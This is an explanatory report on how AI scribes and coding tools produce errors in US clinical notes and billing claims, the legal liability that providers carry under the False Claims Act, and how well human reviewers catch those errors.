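# Human review of AI-generated clinical notes and billing codes: what it requires and how to document it

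## What is an AI-generated clinical claim, and who is responsible for it?

A clinical claim is a request for payment for medical care, together with the statements in the medical record that support it. Doctors and hospitals in the United States mostly bill after giving care. A clinician writes a note of what happened, the clinician or a billing specialist turns the note into standard codes for the illness and the service, and the provider sends those codes to an insurer or to a public programme such as Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. For many claims, AI software now drafts the note, suggests diagnoses or picks codes, and at some organisations it releases the bill without a person checking it.

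Providers that use such software usually say that a human reviews its output. That can mean anything from carefully comparing the output with what the patient said to clicking a button marked "sign". The difference matters legally because the provider is responsible for the bill no matter who or what drafted it. Under the False Claims Act, the US law against false claims for federal money, a false bill can cost the provider many times what the bill brought in.

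### From the conversation to the payment

Mr Hale, an invented patient, is 72 and has traditional Medicare, in which the government pays the doctor directly. He sees his family doctor, Dr Osei, about his blood pressure, which one drug keeps under control. He mentions that his ankles swelled after a long flight last month and that the swelling went down within two days. Osei listens to his lungs and hears nothing abnormal, but doesn't say so. "If the swelling comes back," Osei tells him, "we'd want to check for heart failure." Osei renews the prescription and the visit ends.

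A phone on the desk has recorded all this, with Hale's permission. It runs an ambient scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. According to *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026), speech recognition turns the sound into text, a second component works out who said what, and a large language model condenses the result into a note. The model drops the small talk and sorts the rest under headings such as history, examination and plan. Because the scribe works from sound, doctors have had to change their habits. One physician in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* now speaks her examination findings aloud so that they reach the note. Osei did not, so the draft has no lung examination. The draft also includes a diagnosis that Osei never made. Under "assessment", it lists "hypertension, stable" and "heart failure,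 stable, monitor for swelling".

Osei skims the draft between patients, finds it fluent and signs it. From the signed note, a coding tool proposes a level 4 office visit, with diagnosis codes for hypertension and heart failure. A coder, a specialist in billing rules, compares the codes with the note, sees that they match and accepts them. The billing system sends the claim to Medicare's contractor, which pays it.

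The right code was level 3. Under the American Medical Association's coding rules, the level of an office visit depends on how much time the doctor spends or how difficult the medical decisions are. A visit for one stable chronic illness treated with a prescription drug is normally level 3, and a visit for two such illnesses is normally level 4, which pays a few tens of dollars more.

| Step | What AI writes or chooses | Who could check it, and against what |
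|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Nothing yet; the scribe only records | The doctor, by saying findings aloud |
| Draft note | The wording, what to leave out, who said what | The doctor, against memory and any recording or transcript the clinic keeps |
| Signature | In some systems, a prompt to add or sharpen a diagnosis | The doctor, against the patient's actual condition |
| Codes | The visit level and the diagnosis codes | A coder, against the signed note |
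| Claim | With autonomous coding, whether any person sees it before it goes out | Billing staff, against the codes, the note and the payer's rules |
| Payment | At some insurers, which claims to flag or pay at a lower level | The payer's auditor, against the medical record, often after payment |

The coder in this story did the job properly but had no chance of finding the error, because the coder checked the claim against the note and the note was wrong. Osei was the only reviewer who had been in the room. After Osei signed, every later check compared the claim with the same incorrect note.

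### Two senses of "claim"

The statement "Mr Hale has heart failure" in his medical record is a claim in the everyday sense, an assertion. In billing, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses "claim" to mean a request for payment for services. The request depends on the assertion. By billing level 4, the clinic in effect told Medicare that Osei had managed two chronic illnesses that day. Osei had managed one, so the request was false, even though the coder applied the rules to the note correctly.

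Some errors in the record don't affect the bill. If the draft had put Hale on a flight to Denver when he went to Dallas, no code would have changed. A bill can also be false when the note is accurate, if the software picks a higher code than the note supports. Upcoding means billing a code that pays more than the care or the record supports, so it includes both this case and Hale's, where the record supported level 4 but the care did not. An omission, something relevant that was said or done but is missing from the note, can lead the provider to bill too little, or to bill correctly but have nothing to show an auditor.

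### The tools and how widely providers use them

Ambient scribes are the most common of these products. In a 2026 survey of executives at 120 health systems, 68% had adopted AI for clinical note-taking, 43% for "clinical documentation improvement", and 36% for coding (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 2026). Clinical documentation improvement software searches a record for diagnoses the clinician has left out or described too vaguely and prompts the clinician to add them. These figures may be too high because they may include systems that only plan to adopt AI. The survey reportedly found that 75% of systems use at least one AI application, but *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) gives the same 75% as the share that "have implemented or plan to implement" one.

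Surveys of doctors give lower figures than surveys of executives. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 28% of the nearly 1,700 physicians polled by the American Medical Association in early 2026 used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. Doximity, a professional network for physicians, found 29% using ambient listening or scribes last winter, up from 20% the spring before. Part of the gap is that some clinicians who have a tool don't use it. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes an academic health system that gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, about half of them had tried it, and one in five visit notes included its output.

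Coding software comes in two forms, which differ in how much human review they allow. AI-assisted coding proposes billing or diagnosis codes for a person to accept or change, as in Hale's case. Autonomous coding assigns the codes itself and releases some claims without a person checking each one. Pennic (2026), in *Your Health Deploys Fathom Autonomous Medical Coding Platform Across All Service Lines*, reports that one American care organisation with about a million patient visits a year lets software code 95.5% of them with no human involvement. The figure is promotional, but if it is accurate, the software codes roughly 955,000 visits a year without a human coder. For those visits, the clinician's signature on the note is the last human step before the bill, and people can review the codes only by checking a sample.

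### How codes set the payment

The fee for an office visit depends on its level, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) for established patients. AI scribes seem to raise these levels. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), an account of a closed workshop with executives from providers, insurers and technology firms, cites a multihospital system that introduced a scribe and then saw level 5 visits rise by 5% and level 4 visits by 7% among established patients. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month. That figure comes from a report on the customers of one scribe vendor, Suki, so it is probably better than typical. Insurers at the workshop also described an immediate jump in coding when providers started using AI tools.

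Doctors in a hurry have always left things out of their notes, and a fuller note can justify a higher code that the doctor had already earned, so higher levels alone are not evidence of false billing. The Peterson Health Technology Institute counts the increase as a problem for medical spending even where the coding is accurate. A provider cannot tell from revenue figures whether the increase comes from honest, more complete notes or from systematic upcoding, so someone has to go back to the visits to check.

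For inpatient stays, Medicare pays hospitals a largely fixed sum based on the diagnosis-related group assigned from the patient's codes. A recorded complication can move the stay into a higher-paying group. For example, Medicare usually pays more for a pneumonia patient whose chart also lists acute respiratory failure. A prompt may suggest such a diagnosis and a tired doctor may accept it, and that one diagnosis can change the payment for the whole stay.

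Risk adjustment means paying a health plan more for sicker members, as measured by their recorded diagnosis codes. It matters most in Medicare Advantage, where Medicare pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member. If Hale had belonged to such a plan, the heart failure code could have raised what Medicare paid the plan for him throughout the next year. The visit level would have mattered far less. The money goes first to the plan, though some plans share it with the medical groups that record the diagnoses.

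### What the signature and the certification assert

Osei vouched for the note by signing it, and the clinic separately vouched for the claim. CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), which instructs the contractors that examine Medicare claims, governs the signature. A scribe does not have to sign the note. The treating clinician's signature affirms that it "adequately documents the care provided", whoever typed it. CMS has since applied this principle to AI. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that, under a July 2025 fact sheet, a clinician must sign an AI-transcribed record to authenticate it. If the signature is electronic, CMS holds both the person named in the signature and the provider responsible for the authenticity of the information.

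These instructions do not require signers to record how they checked a draft or what they checked it against. The closest CMS comes is a passage on rubber stamps, which it permits only for signers with a physical disability. The passage says that a provider who uses the stamp certifies having reviewed the document. Signing with a click presumably certifies at least as much, but CMS does not say so explicitly.

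The assertion on the claim is broader. On the standard paper form, the CMS-1500, the physician certifies to CMS that the information is "true, accurate and complete" and that the claim complies with the programme's rules, whether the physician or a billing company submits it. In the wording reproduced in CHPW's *Medical Claim Form*, the signer also certifies that the services were medically necessary and that the signer provided them personally or, with some exceptions, directly supervised the employee who did. A similar regulation, available on FindLaw, covers Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. It requires claim forms to include a certification of truth and a warning about prosecution.

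Most providers bill electronically and promise CMS once, when they enrol, that the claims they send will be accurate, complete and truthful. The *Medicare Electronic Data Interchange Enrollment Agreement* used by Palmetto GBA, a Medicare contractor, makes the provider responsible for every claim from "itself, its employees, or its agents". This includes claims that software submits without human review as well as those a coder has checked.

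### The False Claims Act and the vendor's contract

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not an honest mistake. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it bears on the government's decision to pay. The government can sue, and so can a relator, a private whistleblower who sues on its behalf and shares any recovery. Each violation carries a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619, according to *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The defendant also owes three times the government's loss, which a court may in some circumstances reduce to no less than double. The penalty amounts date from July 2025 and still apply.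 Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep them because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of price data needed for the yearly increase.

When bills are small, the penalties are much larger than the damages. Suppose the step from level 3 to level 4 overpaid the clinic by $40, and the clinic had the knowledge required for liability. Hale's visit would expose the clinic to $120 in tripled damages and at least $14,308 in penalties. If a coding tool made the same error in a thousand visits, the damages would rise to $120,000 and the minimum penalties to $14.3 million. Most cases settle, often for far less than the maximum, but the parties take those sums into account when they negotiate.

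The standard contract with a software vendor usually leaves this risk with the provider. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, many vendors make the customer solely responsible for regulatory compliance and refuse to warrant that the service will be free of errors. Some also require an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. It is almost always one-way, so the provider must protect the vendor against claims over billing errors and gets no such protection in return. Even under a more generous contract, the vendor would only reimburse the provider afterwards. The provider would still be bound by its own promise to Medicare, which is not a party to the contract.

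McGuireWoods expects the government to go further and use such clauses as evidence against providers. A signed disclaimer shows that the vendor warned the provider about the tool's mistakes before the first claim went out, and a one-way indemnity shows that the provider accepted responsibility in writing for finding them. If the provider then checked nothing, a prosecutor could use the contract to help prove reckless disregard. This is a forecast by defence lawyers, who cite no case in which the argument has succeeded. A provider could reply that nearly all software comes with a disclaimer, and that a general warning about errors does not identify which claim is wrong. That reply is much stronger if the provider looked for errors after being warned.

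Vendors sometimes advertise a "clean claim" rate above 98%, which measures how often payers accept a claim without sending it back for correction. Hale's claim would have counted as clean. Vendors can also be liable under the False Claims Act, because it covers those who cause false claims. Graves notes in *Navigating the False Claims Act in the Age of AI* that the government has already pursued a medical-records software company that took kickbacks from drug manufacturers in return for having its product suggest their drugs to doctors. A case against the vendor does not release the provider that sent the bill.

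## What errors do AI-written notes and AI-assigned codes contain?

Mr Hale's draft note had two errors, the missing lung examination and the diagnosis of heart failure. Only the diagnosis changed the bill.

Most errors in AI-written notes are of four kinds. An invention is a statement that nothing in the visit supports. An omission is relevant information missing from the note. A wrong attribution assigns a real statement to the wrong person or source. Overstated certainty or severity presents a possibility as a fact, a plan as a completed act, or a mild condition as a serious one. The examples below come from two studies of scribe software, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026).

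| Error | Example | Likely effect on payment |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A history of osteoporosis that nothing supports | Raises it if someone codes the diagnosis and the diagnosis counts toward payment |
| Omission | The doctor tells the patient it looks like gastroenteritis; the note has the advice but no diagnosis | Lowers it, or leaves a correct bill without support |
| Wrong attribution | The note lists a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's | Raises it if someone adds a diagnosis to match the drug |
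| Overstated certainty or severity | The note records a heart tracing (ECG) as done when the clinic has yet to arrange it | Raises it if the clinic bills for the test |

Overstated certainty affects payment most directly, because US coding rules depend on how sure the clinician is. In an outpatient note, a coder cannot code a diagnosis marked "possible" or "suspected" and must code the symptom instead. If Hale's note had read "ankle swelling, resolved; check for heart failure if it returns", the coder could not have coded heart failure. By contrast, if an inpatient's diagnosis is still "possible" or "probable" at discharge, the hospital may generally code it as if the doctor had confirmed it.

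An unsupported "possible" diagnosis can therefore bring a hospital more money, and AI tools can carry one from a note into later documents. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, use the term "diagnostic overcall" for an unsupported possibility that AI adds to the record. They took 300 past hospital admissions, had one model insert an unconfirmed diagnosis into a note, and had other models write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The main model repeated the inserted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The model nearly always kept the word "possible" or a similar qualifier, and the usual quality scores for summaries didn't change. The insertions were artificial, and a clinician who reviewed 24 of them thought the record supported ten. Of the other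 14, seven reached the summary, which is where a hospital coder looks for diagnoses that remain open at discharge.

### A physical examination over the telephone

Two of the three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote notes of telephone consultations as if the clinician had physically examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

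A clinical note separates the history, which is what the patient reports, from the examination, which is what the clinician observes. The scribe moved the patient's description of that rash from the history to the examination. The patient may well have had the rash, and every word of the description could be accurate, but the note still attributes the patient's account to the clinician and records an examination that never took place. Another note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinician's measurements, and recorded it incorrectly as 13.7°C.

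Fox and colleagues counted 42 findings of this kind, which amount to about 13 distinct errors in ten consultations. They give no rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations were remote.

Before 2021, the extent of the examination helped set the level of an office visit, so this error could have raised the payment directly. The level now depends on time or on the difficulty of the decisions, so an invented examination doesn't raise it but can still affect the claim indirectly. "Red, raised rash on both forearms" supports a diagnosis better as a doctor's observation than as a patient's description, so an auditor checking whether the record supports the code would be relying on something no clinician saw. The false examination could also make a telephone visit look like an in-person one, which matters where the payer has different rules for the two. A coder who knows that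 the visit was by telephone can spot the contradiction without a recording, but Hale's coder had no such clue.

### The audit of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most in August 2026. One product wrote two versions of each note. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of real British clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted the kinds of details that scribes tend to get wrong.

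AI models counted the errors. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of failure in each of eleven readings and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared those candidates with the full transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate if doing so was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 of the 5,898 candidates, about one in ten. Several searches often found the same mistake, so the 618 represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

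At least one upheld error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because one product received transcripts and the other two received audio. The rate also varied by type of consultation, from 43.4% of notes on the British recordings to 28.3% on the American visits and lower still on the invented cases, so a clinic with a different mix of patients should expect a different rate.

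The test was harsher than normal use in one respect, because the scribes had no access to patient records. When a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, they made it up. One scribe named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe connected to the clinic's records would usually have the name already. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

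The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. That error would probably not change a bill. Errors with more obvious billing consequences were less frequent. The panel upheld 32 findings in which a note recorded a planned investigation as already done, and 14 in which it turned options under discussion into prescriptions or orders. These can affect billing because a clinic can bill for an ECG, and the decision to prescribe a drug counts toward the level of a visit. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately withdrew it and chose a wrist brace, and two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied.

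Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12 others, so the panel probably raised few false alarms. But the clinicians also judged all 13 candidates in the samples that the panel had considered important but rejected to be genuine errors. It's unclear from these checks whether the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with a list of suspected errors. In another exercise, the physician co-author reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, reached a view on eight, and called none of those eight rejections wrong.

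### Why an error rate needs a standard

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on the instruction to reject anything defensible. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 reassess 1,295 of the candidates, from 115 notes, with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. They told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor. The model upheld 79.0% of the candidates, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

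Text under the wrong heading accounts for some of the difference between the strict and lenient reviews. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of these candidate errors, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Both results are reasonable, because misplaced text is worth fixing but easy to defend if the fact is correct. The choice of model also mattered. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone found errors in 54.8% of the same notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.

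Human reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Different standards may also explain why omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier audits, mostly by human reviewers, but 23.1% in this audit.

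The error rate also depends on whether one counts sentences or notes. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented material in 1.47% of them. If errors occurred independently, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance (1 − 0.9853³⁰) of containing at least one. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a buyer would still get a very different impression of the same product from the per-note rate than from the per-sentence rate.

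How an error count treats inferences matters most for billing. One vendor's research team cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported. If a patient mentions taking metformin, a diabetes drug, and the scribe writes "type 2 diabetes", a doctor might call that inference reasonable. But a coder is not allowed to assign a diagnosis from a drug alone, and the patient might take metformin for something else. A vendor that counts the inference as correct will report a low error rate and still produce notes that lead to unsupported claims.

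### What physicians found in their own notes

Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate AI-drafted notes from their own visits. At UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes during July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations (statements the AI made up) in 11.5%, and real remarks that the AI had misattributed or included by mistake in 9.3%. They had no concerns about roughly two-thirds of the rated drafts. Fox and colleagues found omissions in a similar share of notes, 15.4%.

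The physicians rated each type of error they found by the risk of harm if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Of the 142 ratings, 119 fell between 1 and 3. But 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error rated 4 or 5, such as a wrong drug dose in the plan or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

Those scores measure risk to the patient and are a poor guide to risk to the claim. A missing discussion of a CT scan scored 5 but would be unlikely to raise a bill. The false diabetes diagnosis scored 4, and in a Medicare Advantage plan it could also raise what Medicare pays for the patient for a year. The unsupported osteoporosis diagnosis scored 3. A clinic that wanted to protect both its patients and its claims would have to score each error separately for patient risk and claim risk.

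In the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the AI had drafted them. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A low figure may mean that the draft was good or that the physician barely read it, and the percentages are not enough to determine which.

The doctors were volunteers who rated draft notes from their own visits from memory, a median of 3.9 hours later and without a transcript. If a doctor forgot a remark that the scribe had left out, the rating would not reflect the omission. The software is also more than two years old, so the percentages describe an early product in real use rather than the current state of the art.

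### How notes by humans compare

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, though few studies have counted them by the same method used for AI notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison of notes from the same encounters, which found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Because the vendor had an incentive to favor its own product, the finding that the AI notes did worse is believable. The size of the difference is less believable because the raters answered a single yes-or-no question, and the high rate in physicians' notes suggests they may have counted harmless differences in wording as hallucinations.

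In a larger comparison, also cited there, eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers wrote up five standard primary-care cases. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes were AI-written, scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality. Standard cases favor human note-takers, though, because the people writing them up aren't working through a full day of notes. Busy clinicians also copy text from earlier notes, which carries old errors forward much as software does. In older research, duplicated text made up 54% to 78% of successive notes in hospital records.

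The available comparisons somewhat favour human notes, but those contain errors too. For a claim, the kind of error matters. A hurried doctor typing from memory mostly leaves things out, which tends to lower the bill. An AI scribe leaves things out and also adds fluent but unsupported detail.

### Codes assigned by AI

There is less evidence about codes than about notes. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., 2024) found that GPT-4, the best model tested, gave the exact code for an official description less than half the time. That result is a poor guide to current coding products, because the study tested whether a general chatbot had memorised code numbers, GPT-4 is several generations old, and a coding product can look codes up.

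Vendors of current products tend to publish figures on speed and payer acceptance, neither of which measures accuracy. Academic work hasn't filled the gap. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews generative AI in hospital administration up to August 2026. Only four of the 17 empirical studies it selected dealt with coding, quality reporting or safety reports. It describes efficiency gains in coding that varied between users and specialties, but gives no error rate against expert coders. The selection was not exhaustive, but it suggests that hospitals buying such a tool can rely little on published accuracy figures.

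The nearest reported comparison comes from quality reporting, where staff extract data about care from patient charts. Software and humans agreed 90% of the time, and four of the ten disagreements came from human mistakes. A test that treats the human answer as correct would have counted those four as software errors. Agreement can also hide errors. Hale's coder agreed with the tool, and the claim was still false.

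People also often assign the wrong code. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (OIG) reported in 2014 that 42% of Medicare claims for office visits and similar services in 2010 had the wrong code, with some billing too much and others too little. The rules for choosing a billing level have since become simpler, so the figure isn't a current baseline. But it shows that trained people reading the same records often disagree about the level. An AI tool that matched a hospital's past coding perfectly would also reproduce any errors in it.

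### The $942 million estimate

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 insurers that cover more than 100 million people, estimated that more complex coding had cost its companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. It attributes much of the increase to AI. The extra cost is less than $10 per covered person over the two years.

*AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that the association examined bills for hospital inpatients and found that $653 million of the increase came from secondary conditions, meaning those other than the main reason for the stay. The association then checked whether treatment had risen to match. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded excess acid in the body rose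 by 33%. Hospitals also diagnosed more anaemia in these patients, but blood transfusions did not increase. The association concluded that AI was finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients".

The evidence linking the rise to AI is circumstantial. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that the rise coincided with the spread of AI coding tools to more than 60% of hospital systems, and that many of the added diagnoses can be based on a single laboratory value, which software finds easily. The association named no hospitals or vendors and did not show that any particular diagnosis was improper. One of its executives acknowledged that several factors contribute to the increase. Another, Razia Hashmi, said there could be "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely, according to Muoio's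 *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026).

Hospitals reply that their patients are older and sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), published before the estimate, had already called such claims unsubstantiated and pointed to the ageing population. An earlier Blue Cross analysis, from March 2026, found the growth in complex coding concentrated in 10% of hospitals, as HealthLeaders reports. Ageing does not easily explain that concentration, since patients at the other 90% presumably aged too.

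*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies that make the billing tools argue their software corrects years of under-documentation, and that the fault lies with the billing system rather than with AI. HFMA (2026), the hospital finance managers' association, reports a similar argument about the March analysis from an expert on the provider side, who credits the increase to more accurate documentation rather than upcoding. At the hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of maternity admissions coded with anaemia from blood loss rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in about three years. The hospitals could have missed cases before or could be coding too many now, and the rise alone doesn't show which.

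Transfusion is a crude test of whether a patient really had anaemia. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* criticises the March analysis for counting an anaemia diagnosis without a transfusion as a mismatch. Doctors usually reserve transfusions for severe cases and manage milder ones with iron and repeat blood tests, which a hospital's claim may not show. Digital Health Insights notes that the March analysis also did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used.

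### More complete coding and false coding

The dispute is hard to settle from claims because a correct new diagnosis and a false one cost the insurer the same. But under national coding rules, a secondary diagnosis counts on an inpatient claim only if someone evaluated it, treated it or tested for it, or if it prolonged the stay or required more nursing.

In a hypothetical example, software suggests a code for anaemia from blood loss for three patients who have each had a caesarean section. One of them, Ms Abbott, has a lower blood count than before, and her doctor diagnoses anaemia, prescribes iron and orders another test. Her code is right even if the hospital has never coded such cases before, and the higher payment results from more complete coding.

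Ms Byrne has the same blood count. Her doctor accepts the prompt and nobody follows up. She may have anaemia, but the code doesn't belong on the claim unless somebody evaluated or monitored it. Christopher Whaley, a health economist quoted in Bot Mutiny, thinks many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some "don't influence the patient's care" and still raise the payment.

Ms Cole's blood count is normal, but the software picked up a result from an earlier admission, so her code is false.

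None of the three had a transfusion, so the insurers' test would flag all of them, including Ms Abbott. A reviewer with the chart could tell them apart in a few minutes by checking the dated blood results, the doctor's assessment and the orders that followed.

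## How many errors do human reviewers miss, and why?

The catch rate is the share of errors in a draft that a reviewer finds and corrects. Measuring it requires knowing how many errors the draft contained, not just how many were corrected. Few studies of AI drafts have had that information, and the best known of them used messages to patients rather than clinical notes.

### Twenty doctors and eighteen drafts

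Many American health systems now use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians reviewed each draft, edited it if they wished and "sent" it.

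Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts that contained an error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach bug.

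At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, the 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, though one caught all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

Of the 20 physicians, 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits, and at least 65% left the error in place. At least four physicians must therefore have edited each faulty draft and still sent the error, so edits are not reliable evidence of careful review.

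Twenty people is a small sample. For an error that 13 of 20 missed, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%. The artificial setting could also have raised or lowered the miss rate, because physicians may take less care when no patient can be harmed, or more care when researchers are watching.

Reviewing a reply to a portal message also differs from reviewing a visit note. The physicians in this study could compare the draft reply with the patient's written message, and they judged it mostly by their medical knowledge. A doctor reviewing a scribe's note was at the visit, which should help, but often has only memory to check the note against, and the note is usually longer than a reply. A coder's task differs even more from the one studied, and none of the four errors involved billing.

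The one-third figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch in notes or codes, but it undermines the assumption that a qualified doctor with both the draft and the patient's own words will reliably stop a serious error.

### Who did the reviewing in the 63.6% to 7.8% study

Older research on dictation gives a much more reassuring result: the share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. People now cite this result in discussions of AI scribes. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, uses it to support the statement that human review "makes a meaningful difference".

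The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), covers 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. Speech-recognition software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. To find the errors at each stage, the researchers made their own transcript of each recording, playing it repeatedly and at different speeds. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, either directly or indirectly, for example through a billing error.

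| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 errors, or 91%. The doctors removed 20 of the remaining 41, or about half. These are net figures, so a doctor who fixed two errors and introduced one would count as removing one. In office notes, the type closest to what a scribe writes after a visit, the doctors' review cut the number of errors from 17 to 9.

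Most of the improvement therefore came from people whose whole job was to correct the text. An ambient scribe normally sends its draft straight to the clinician, so no transcriptionist corrects it first. The 7.8% figure is good evidence for hiring transcriptionists, but little evidence of what happens when a busy doctor is the only reviewer.

The two studies look less contradictory when only the doctors' catches are compared. Doctors caught about half of the significant errors in one study and about a third in the other. With 41 errors in one study and 20 physicians in the other, chance could explain much of the gap. A higher catch rate would also be expected with dictation, because the doctors had composed every word of the notes and speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", while a scribe's mistakes usually make sense. However,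 the dictating doctors saw only the errors that a professional had already missed, which were probably harder to catch.

Even people who searched for errors as a research task missed some. Two annotators independently marked up a sample of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the missed errors involved trivial words.

### What British doctors report

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners (GPs) in the United Kingdom in August 2025, of whom 141 used an ambient scribe. Of these users, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Just over half described the errors as insignificant or minor, but 14% said the errors had significant to critical implications.

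The survey shows that many doctors edit their drafts. It can't show what share of errors they catch, because doctors can't report errors they didn't notice. "Correcting" nearly every note could also include style changes unrelated to accuracy.

Comparing these answers with the audit by Fox and colleagues cannot show how many errors the GPs missed. The share of faulty notes in that audit ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard, and the products and patients differed too. The GPs were also early adopters, and Blease and colleagues warn that such doctors may judge the technology generously.

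### Coders who check AI suggestions

No published study seems to report what share of errors coders catch when they check AI-proposed codes. Researchers have mostly measured how fast coders work and how accurate the final codes are.

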